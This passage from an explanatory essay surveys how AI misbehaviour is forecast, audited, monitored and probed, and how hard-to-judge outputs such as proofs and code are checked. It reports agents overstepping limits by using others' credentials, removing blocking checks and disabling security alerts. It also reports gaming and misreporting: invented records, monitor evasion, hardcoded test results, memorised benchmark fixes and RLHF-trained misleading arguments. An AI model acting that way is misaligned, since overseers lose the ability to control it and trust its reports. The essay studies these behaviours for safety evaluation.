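OpenAI could check the forecasts after release, which is rarely possible with safety tests. Across three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour had changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. In the categories that OpenAI's set of difficult prompts also covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts.

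Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with the assumption that rates would stay the same as in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than this assumption, partly because many rates barely changed. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by at least half.

The simulation's worst error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for information. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.

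Simulating an agent's work is harder because its actions depend on files and websites that may have changed since the original task, so another model has to invent the responses from the agent's tools. At first, a GPT-5.4-based judge shown a real and a simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator had access to the original files, records of past tool responses and other information. A stronger model might still notice differences that this judge missed.

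A model might also recognize a test from the earlier replies in the conversations, because a different model wrote them. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) examines this problem in tests that give a model a record of misaligned actions, as if it had already taken them, and check whether it continues or confesses. A misaligned model could pass every time if it could reliably distinguish this false history from its own actions.

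Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also made forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those from recent private data. That is accurate enough for a rough estimate, at least for OpenAI's chatbots.

Realistic prompts don't make rare failures easier to catch, so a simulation of one million conversations will probably still miss a failure that happens once in ten million.

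### Audits and monitoring after release

OpenAI also uses auditing agents, which are models given a lot of computing power to search for misbehaviour. According to Infobae, these agents found models using other people's credentials to finish tasks, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records without telling the user. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* notes that such results depend on the auditors' access and resources and, like the results of other searches for failures, don't show how often models fail.

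A tester who finds a transcript of bad behavior also has to judge whether the model would have behaved the same way outside the audit. Anthropic's alignment researchers chose their main case studies from transcripts in which the model didn't mention being evaluated. They acknowledge that this is far from sufficient. One reason is that a model may recognize a test without saying so.

Developers who monitor a model after release don't have to imitate real use. OpenAI automatically monitors everything GPT-6 Astra does with tools for outside customers, and Williams and colleagues check their forecasts against data from after release. But users may encounter a failure before the developer does.

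The monitor also has to recognise the failure. OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when researchers ask it to carry out sabotage. Agents can also interfere with monitoring by accident. A user told one OpenAI agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent turned off security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them too.

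Ordinary business data can't provide the missing information. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out that clicks, retention and completed tasks show whether a product meets the company's goals, but not whether it helps users check its answers. A user who accepts a convincing false answer may be counted as satisfied.

A model might also behave well only when it expects monitoring. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a model that handles sensitive data and concludes that nobody is likely to log its actions. In samples of real use, they confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT replies, but these figures include only reasoning that the models wrote down.

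## Reading a model's internal states instead of its outputs

A model that recognises tests can behave well in all of them, so its test outputs may never show how it behaves elsewhere. Anyone with the model's weights can also record the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and these sometimes contain information that the answer doesn't. In experiments so far, though, auditors have usually learned at least as much by questioning the model cleverly.

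### Training a probe

A language model processes text in several dozen steps called layers. In each layer, it computes a list of numbers, often thousands long, for every token. These lists are the model's internal states, or activations. A token's state can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the last token's state in the final layer.

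Nobody decides in advance what these numbers mean. A linear probe tests whether they contain a particular piece of information. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model's states distinguish true statements from false ones, and that each state has only two numbers:

| Statement | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 2 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain (false) | −1 | 1 |
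| Rome is in Italy (true) | 3 | −2 |
| Rome is in Peru (false) | −2 | −2 |

The probe multiplies each number $h$ by a weight $w$, adds a constant $b$, and turns the sum into a probability that the statement is true:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1h_1+w_2h_2+b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights and the constant until the probabilities fit the labels. Here the first number varies with whether the statement is true and the second only with the city, so training might produce weights of 1.5 and 0 and a constant of 0. If "Oslo is in Norway" produces the state (2, 4), the sum is 3 and the probe gives the statement a 95% chance of being true.

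A real model's internal states contain so many numbers that a probe can fit a few hundred examples perfectly even if their labels are random. Testers therefore score the probe on new statements, preferably about cities that weren't in those examples. They also repeat the procedure with shuffled labels, which should bring the score down to chance.

### Features and interventions

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need labelled examples of what the tester is looking for. It is a small network that learns a large set of directions, called features, and is trained to closely approximate each internal state as a sum of only a few of them. The tester then works out what a feature stands for from the texts that activate it, or has a language model do so.

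Other tools translate internal states into words more directly. The logit lens applies the model's final step to an earlier layer, which shows the words the model would favour if it stopped there. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about internal states, and a natural-language autoencoder writes a description of a state. Both use language models, so their answers and descriptions can be wrong.

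Finding information in a state doesn't show that the model uses it. In the table, the second number indicates which city a statement is about, but the model may not use it to choose between "true" and "false". To find out, researchers change the state while the model is running and see whether the answer changes. Steering adds to the numbers in the state, for example adding −4 to change the first number from 2 to −2. Activation patching replaces the state with one from another run, or from another version of the model. A large enough change in any direction can disrupt a model, so careful researchers also test random directions for comparison.

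### Facts that never reach the output

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used a probe to look for facts that a model has but doesn't express. They gave three open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) roughly 1,700 questions with a single right answer, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers at temperature 1 and had another model grade them. If the reference answer wasn't among the samples, they added it.

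They then compared four ways of scoring the answers. Three used only the model's output probabilities: the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when the prompt asked whether the answer was correct. The fourth was a linear probe on the model's internal state after it had read the question and the answer. For each question, a method's score was the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which it ranked the right one higher.

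One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, gave these results:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
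| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model's probability of writing each answer ranks the right one higher in three pairs, and the probe ranks it higher in all eight. But the probe gave even "Volvo Buses", a right answer, less than a 50% chance of being right.

The probe beat every output-based method on all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, it scored 40% higher in relative terms than the best of them, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. Asking the model to check an answer was always the best output-based method, so testers could still get some of what the models failed to write by asking differently.

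For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the model never produced the right answer, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong one. The share falls to 7.2% when the model must also have given that answer a probability below 1%. Gwern's reminder that sampling can't prove the absence of knowledge seems to hold even for a thousand samples.

Some of these cases may be luck. If a question drew only four different wrong answers, a random ranking would put the right answer first a fifth of the time. It is less likely that the probe learned the facts from its own training, because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on separate questions and made sure these didn't give away the test answers.

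The probe's practical benefit was limited because the correct answer was sometimes missing from the samples. At temperature 0 the models answered 21.2% of the questions correctly. Choosing the sampled answer the probe scored highest raised this to 23.7%, and it would have been 32.0% if the samples had always included the correct answer. Gekhman and colleagues didn't test larger models because the method needs so many samples.

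### Misjudging who wrote a text

A model's answer about a text can also contradict information about that text in its internal states. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. He tested the base and post-trained version of each model on chat messages cut to 25 words, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. He compared probes on the models' internal states with the probabilities the models gave to the answers "AI" and "human".

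The median probe had an AUROC of about 0.83 on the chat messages, 0.97 on the newspaper segments and over 0.99 on the textbook summaries. With shuffled labels, the average was 0.50. The models' own answers were often close to chance, and some were far below it. The post-trained Qwen3 8B, for instance, had an AUROC of about 0.18 on the newspaper segments, so it usually leaned more towards "AI" for human texts than for machine texts. A general bias towards answering "human" can't explain this, because it would affect human and machine texts equally.

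Post-trained versions did worse than their base models in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average drop was equivalent to an AUROC falling from 0.50 to about 0.4, although individual results depended a lot on the prompt's wording.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Desai and colleagues that the best models now recognise 97% of machine texts. But Laubrock's models were much smaller, and many of his texts were much shorter. In a pilot test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 labelled at most 7% and 14%, respectively, of their own short chat messages as AI. Opus's confidence ratings still ranked the messages fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.90 depending on the prompt.

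A classifier that only counted words did as well as the probes or better, so the clues were in the words themselves. The probes' success is less remarkable for that reason, since it would be surprising if the model's internal states had lost those clues. The probes also hadn't found a general sign of machine writing. When Laubrock applied probes trained on newspaper segments to the chat messages, they tended to rank the messages in the wrong order.

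Interventions gave better evidence of where the answers went wrong. Laubrock copied internal states between the base and fine-tuned versions of two models. From the middle layers on, copying the states at the question, which came after the text, transferred the change in the answers, but copying the states at the text didn't. Fine-tuning had apparently changed how the models used what they had read to answer the question.

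In another experiment, he added about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. Its answers improved on the newspaper segments and textbook summaries but became inverted on the chat messages. There, the model followed the same misleading signs as a probe trained on news. A model can evidently learn to use information that a probe finds, even when that information is misleading.

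Post-training can also correct a model's answers. When Laubrock asked models about negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", probes could detect almost perfectly from every model's internal states whether a statement was true, but several base models' answers didn't reflect this until after post-training.

### When a probe misleads

A probe learns whatever separates its labelled examples, which may not be what the tester meant it to detect. If the model was honest in every example, the true answer always matched the answer it was about to give, so the probe may have learned to read either one. Which one it learned matters only when the model lies, and those are the cases the tester needs the probe for.

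In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes trained only on honest contexts ranked true and false almost perfectly backwards in the final layer when the model was deceptive, with an AUROC near zero. Probes trained on both honest and deceptive contexts had an AUROC of 1.000. A probe's failure therefore doesn't show that the information is missing, just as a failed prompt doesn't show that a model lacks an ability.

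Training a probe on more varied examples can also help it cope with unfamiliar writing. Kumar (2026) reports in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* that probes for deception score above 0.96 on clean tests but can fail when the style of the text changes. Training them on several styles brought the average score back to about 0.98, even on styles they hadn't seen. This works only for flaws that someone has already thought of, because the training examples have to be labelled.

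### Auditing planted flaws

To test whether internal access helps in practice, researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Three of four human teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. Sparse autoencoders were among the techniques that helped, but the auditors had several techniques to choose from, so we can't tell how much internal access contributed.

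Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit as often as needed. They planted 14 behaviours across 56 models, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always talk to the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

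Auditing through conversation alone succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool succeeded in 58.0% and didn't need access to the model's internal states. It used another model to write many different openings, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Two similar tools also passed 50%. One had the model write the user's messages, and the other supplied the start of the model's answers. Steering the model's internal states towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models reported faults they didn't have.

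Internal tools helped with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. The tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, agents using internal tools did three or four percentage points worse than agents that only talked to the model.

One of the easier models was biased against AI regulation. Agents discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, but they did best with the plain-text tool, at 15. Agents also failed to follow up good clues. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The autoencoder showed features related to such problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about coding and puzzles.

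In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used access to the weights to train a small add-on that makes a model describe its own behaviour. They trained it using hundreds of models with known planted behaviours. With the add-on, the agent succeeded on 59% of AuditBench runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that read or changed internal states. The add-on's lead over conversation may be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for the plain-text tool. On a copy of Marks's model, the add-on revealed 16 of 52 behaviours but never the objective behind them.

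A tool for reading a model's internal states adds little if prompting the model would already produce an explanation of its behavior. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) therefore controlled the explanations that 720 small models gave. Each model made yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as violating a safety policy only when oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is high. Some models learned to give a true explanation of their rule, some a false one, and the rest none. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. The table shows how often its predictions were correct.

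| Extra information for the agent | Truthful explanation | No explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| What the model said when asked | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |

Asking the model worked best when its answers were truthful and did harm when they weren't. Relevance patching, which estimates how much each part of the input affects the decision, helped in all three cases. The sparse autoencoder and the logit lens didn't help. Zhong and colleagues found that such tools mostly showed what was in the input. For example, they might show that logging was off, whether or not the rule depended on logging.

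### Planted and natural flaws

These audits may still make internal tools look better than they are, because planted flaws can be unusually easy to detect. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in any military discussion. They adjusted the training so that the models showed each quirk about equally often, but the internal tools' success still varied widely between methods. It was often lower when the researchers worked the quirk into a model's normal post-training data, which is closer to how a natural flaw would arise. It was generally much lower still when a model learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers. All these models had only about a billion parameters, so the pattern might differ in larger ones.

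Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested the tools on flaws that nobody had planted. Their program samples 30 answers to each of many prompts, most of them from real conversations, and has a model flag unexpected behaviour. It then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining code that contained a function called randomNum, and 26 of its 30 answers gave the wrong range for the function's results. The names of the function's inputs caused the error. When the program changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 answers contained it.

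Karvonen and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the transcripts and asked it to predict which edits would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders had helped in earlier audits of planted flaws, but none improved these predictions.

The likely reason is that narrow training leaves an idea in the model's states that the prompt doesn't explain. A model trained to keep a secret word may have that word active before anyone has mentioned it, so an auditor only has to look for something out of place. In the randomNum case, by contrast, the cause was part of the prompt. The tools usually showed both the cause and the behaviour but not the connection between them. That connection was explicit in the natural-language autoencoder's output for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

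The test put the tools at a disadvantage because Opus could read the internal states but not change them. Changing them would have come close to running the experiment Opus was meant to predict. Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody needs an internal tool for these flaws, since anyone can edit the prompt and sample again. They still consider the result a bad sign for harder cases, where no edit could settle the question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, calls it an open challenge to give auditing agents a clear advantage with such tools.

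### Use on released models

Developers already use internal evidence for some of those harder cases. In its system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used tools that read the models' internal states to investigate questions such as whether a model had silently recognised a test, was thinking about how it would be graded, or had negative emotions that it didn't express. Karvonen and colleagues note that nobody knows the right answers to these questions, and that Anthropic mostly hedges in the cards about how far to trust the tools.

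The tools can also suggest why a fault occurs, and researchers can then check that explanation by other means. In one published case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian. A natural-language autoencoder pointed to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses untranslated. Karvonen and colleagues looked at this case and three others from the same work, and concluded that Opus could have guessed each cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

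Google has added probes to Gemini models in production, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). A probe takes little extra compute because the model computes its internal states anyway. But a monitor that checks millions of replies must raise very few false alarms, and a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified work by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. At a false-positive rate of 2% on neutral steps, it caught 56.8% of the cases, but at 1% it caught only 18.9%.

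The agents that had falsified the work were Gemini models, but that probe read the internal states of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed their transcripts. The probe could therefore detect only falsification that left some trace in the transcript.

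## Checking answers that the reader cannot judge

Training a probe to pick out false statements requires examples that someone has labelled true or false. For a long proof, a large program or a research paper, there may be nobody who can do the labelling. A reader may follow every sentence of such an answer and still not know whether it is right. Some methods can check the answer without relying on the reader's impression, but each works only for certain kinds of task.

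### Why good writing hides mistakes

Readers rarely check everything. They tend to trust an answer that cites evidence, sticks to one line of argument and uses the right terms. These signs were useful when only experts could write this way, but models can now produce them in wrong answers too.

Suppose a model is right half the time and argues convincingly for 90% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. An answer with a convincing argument is then 82% likely to be right. If training teaches the model to argue convincingly for 80% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy stays the same, that figure drops to 53%, which makes a convincing argument almost worthless as evidence.

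*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary post-training has this effect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. This rewards answers that look right to the raters.

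In one experiment by Wen and colleagues, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers each had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other experiment, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a Python program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The researchers got the right answers to the passage questions from people who had worked without a time limit, and checked the programs with an average of 34 tests per problem.

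| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy hardly improved in any of the three cases. In the first, the readers ended up misjudging 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than random guessing. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, because the students spent slightly longer on programs by the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them.

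Before RLHF, the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, and readers noticed. After RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more believable. Its programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. In one example, a program by the trained model passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easy to find.

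The models had about 7 billion parameters, and readers with more time would probably have caught more errors. For programs, Wen and colleagues based the reward on each problem's two simplest tests rather than on people's judgments, after noticing that the students mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. But people approved wrong answers far less often when the models were rewarded for being correct, so the problem seems to come from what the training rewarded.

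A probe didn't solve the problem either. The method Wen and colleagues tried was little better than guessing on their own model, although it had an AUROC of 99.3% on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. Tools for reading internal states have often done worse on flaws that arose naturally than on planted ones.

### Reviewers who already know the question

Experts can judge a difficult answer if they have spent long enough on the question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) relied on this for the "shadow evaluations" in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that new data no longer resembles the data a model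 was built for.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and computers for experiments. They did all the engineering without human help, and their literature searches impressed the reviewers. But one paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, and each paper's reviewer rejected it. The second agent had tried a handful of signals from inside a model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed its paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

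Both reviewers also complained that the writing made it hard to tell what the agents had done. The agents had responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing their methods, so the papers became more carefully worded while the research stayed weak.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a tiny sample. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, though developers have since released stronger models. Ordinary peer review would be less biased but much less thorough. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

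Even experts may change their minds about a mathematical proof. In February 2026, OpenAI published a model's attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research problems. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company considered at least five attempts likely to be correct but had lost its earlier confidence in another.

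### What Lean checks

Mathematicians can avoid some of this uncertainty by writing a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Every step must follow from a definition, an axiom or a theorem that Lean has already checked. For example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even can write the numbers as $2a$ and $2b$ and their sum as $2(a+b)$. If the proof has $2(a-b)$ by mistake, Lean rejects it, even if the proof is long and the text around the mistake is convincing.

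On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes ten results that OpenAI had published in August, all with Lean proofs, but many of the October results had no such proof.

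Reports count the Lean proofs differently, and OpenAI had said it would keep adding more. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites OpenAI's repository for a figure of about 42% of the main results, while The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) quotes The Economist's figure of 127 papers.

A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. It also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said its own audit found the problems, whereas Infobae credits outside experts. The three withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026). Lean would have caught a sign error of this kind. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician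 at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the unchecked proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

### What a Lean proof leaves open

Lean checks that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but a person still has to check that it is the intended statement. For instance, the natural numbers include no negative numbers, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 when working with them. A translator who forgets this can turn a formula with subtraction into a different claim, and Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong claim. A reader can catch this mistake by checking the definitions and the final statement, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

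The written proof may also differ from the one Lean checked. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids, together with a Lean version. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, compared the two. The Lean code often assumed stronger conditions on certain functions than the corresponding written results did. A result that assumes more is easier to prove, so the Lean version doesn't confirm the written one.

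Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen believes the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two different proofs. So the theorem may be true and the Lean proof sound, but someone who reads the paper to learn why the theorem is true could be studying an argument that nobody has checked.

A Lean proof also doesn't show whether a result is new or worth knowing. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the 722 manuscripts and found seven relevant and one verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Scientific American reports that an earlier result by OpenAI's Astra model was less original than it first seemed, because its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

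Some of the manuscripts are almost unreadable. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior colleague of its writer tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. If such a paper has a Lean proof, mathematicians can rely on the theorem without understanding the paper. Otherwise they have to check the proof themselves, and many of the papers are over 100 pages long.

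In late October, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of modern physics, is mathematically sound. The company kept the proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it, so nobody else could check it.

### Running the code

A program is easier to check than a paper because a tester can run it. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of programming ability, contains 500 problems from open-source projects. The model gets a project's code and a description of a bug, which it has to fix. A script then runs tests that the model hasn't seen and counts the fix as correct only if it passes all of them, so nobody has to read the fix.

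The result depends on the quality of the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. So at least 16% of the whole benchmark, or about 82 problems, had serious faults.

In 35.5% of the reviewed problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working fix that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description didn't mention. One of these problems came from a change that fixed three bugs, and its tests covered all three even though the description included only one.

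Faults like these make models look worse than they are, but memorised solutions make them look better. The projects are public, and every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the engineers considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from the project's release notes.

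OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set, which classed 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable. Those figures leave out tasks that are too easy to pass, which may explain why they are lower.

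The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some tests passed incomplete fixes, and a model may have guessed or remembered what other tests required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

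For someone who wants to use the code, weak tests are more worrying than tests that are too strict. An engineer can look into why a strict test rejected a good program, but nobody has a reason to look into a wrong program that passes. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment had the same problem with the tests they wrote themselves.

### Contradictions

A tester cannot check some answers by reading a proof or running a program, but may find that a model's answers to related questions contradict each other. If a model rates A as more likely than B, B as more likely than C, and C as more likely than A, a tester who knows nothing about A, B or C can still tell that at least one of the ratings is wrong.

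Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed such checks for models that outperform any available evaluator. They found contradictions in all three areas they tried. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4's forecasts of sports records moved back and forth over time, although a record can only improve. A model acting as a judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

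With probabilities, a tester can also calculate the minimum size of the error. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a bridge will open by June and, in a separate conversation, a 45% chance that it will open by December of the same year. A bridge that opens by June has also opened by December, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first. Whatever the right probabilities are, the model's two errors must add up to at least 15 percentage points, so at least one forecast must be off by 7.5 points or more.

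Betting shows the same thing. Someone could sell the model a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the bridge opens by June, and buy one from it for 45 cents that pays $1 if the bridge opens by December. That person starts 15 cents ahead and can't lose, because whenever they owe a dollar on the first ticket, they collect a dollar on the second.

The check doesn't show which forecast is wrong. A model that samples its answers might give 60% once and 45% the next time to the same question, so the tester should ask each question several times and compare the averages. The tester should also ask the questions in separate conversations, because otherwise the model can adjust its second answer to fit the first.

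Some findings that relied on known answers could have come from a check like this instead. In the experiment with Minerva-7B, the framing of the question changed the answer on at least 15 of the 25 facts, and a tester who knew none of the facts could have noticed these changes.

Passing these checks is much weaker evidence that a model is right than failing them is that it is wrong. A model that gives the bridge a 30% chance for both dates is consistent even if the builders finished it last week. Training a model to be consistent might make its mistakes harder to find, if it learns to repeat the same wrong answer everywhere. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, wrong answers became more persuasive partly because the arguments for them stopped contradicting themselves.

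### Help from other models

A person who can't find a mistake may still recognise it when someone points it out. With model-written critiques, one model lists possible errors in another's answer, and the person checks only those. In a debate, two models argue for different answers and attack each other's arguments, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one against an equally able opponent. This works only if the judge can follow the decisive objection. If both sides cite results the judge can't assess, the judge can only pick the side that sounds more convincing.

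In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues reported that debate between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. Wen and colleagues, who include Khan, caution that researchers have tested few methods like this on subtle, misleading errors, the kind people most need help with.

In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools and to a subagent that saw only the finished paper. The subagent didn't recommend acceptance in any round of revision, and in its final reviews it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. For example, it pointed out that six failed statistics don't prove that no statistic could work, which was also Nguyen's main criticism.

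But the reviews mixed the fatal objections with many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. One outside tool, much more lenient than the others, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. Kirgis and colleagues also note that both papers were bad, so the result can't show whether the AI reviewers recognise good research or just reject everything.

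The audit of SWE-Bench Pro allows a more direct comparison between models and people. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Investigator agents then examined each one, with a researcher making the final decision, and five engineers reviewed each task separately. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. In 74% of cases, the engineers' judgments matched the kinds of fault that the agents and researcher had flagged.

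Model judges are cheap enough to use on thousands of answers, but they may share the errors of the models they judge. Suppose each of three judges misses 20% of wrong answers. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.8% of wrong answers will get past all three. But if half of each judge's misses come from a false claim that all three learned from the same web pages, about 10% will get past all three, and adding more judges of the same kind will hardly reduce this.

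OpenAI's figures fit this worry, though they don't prove it. The agents and the engineers differed most on tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Finding this fault means thinking of a mistake that the tests don't cover, and an agent may overlook the same cases as the model that wrote the fix. But the agents also reported fewer faults overall, and a researcher made the final decision on their labels. The engineers also didn't review the 445 tasks that the automatic filter had passed, so any fault that the filter tends to miss would be missing from both counts.

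To compare judges properly, a tester needs a set of answers already known to be right or wrong. The tester can then count how often two judges miss the same error and compare that with the rate expected if their mistakes were independent. On questions that nobody can answer, two judges who agree could both be right or could share a mistake.

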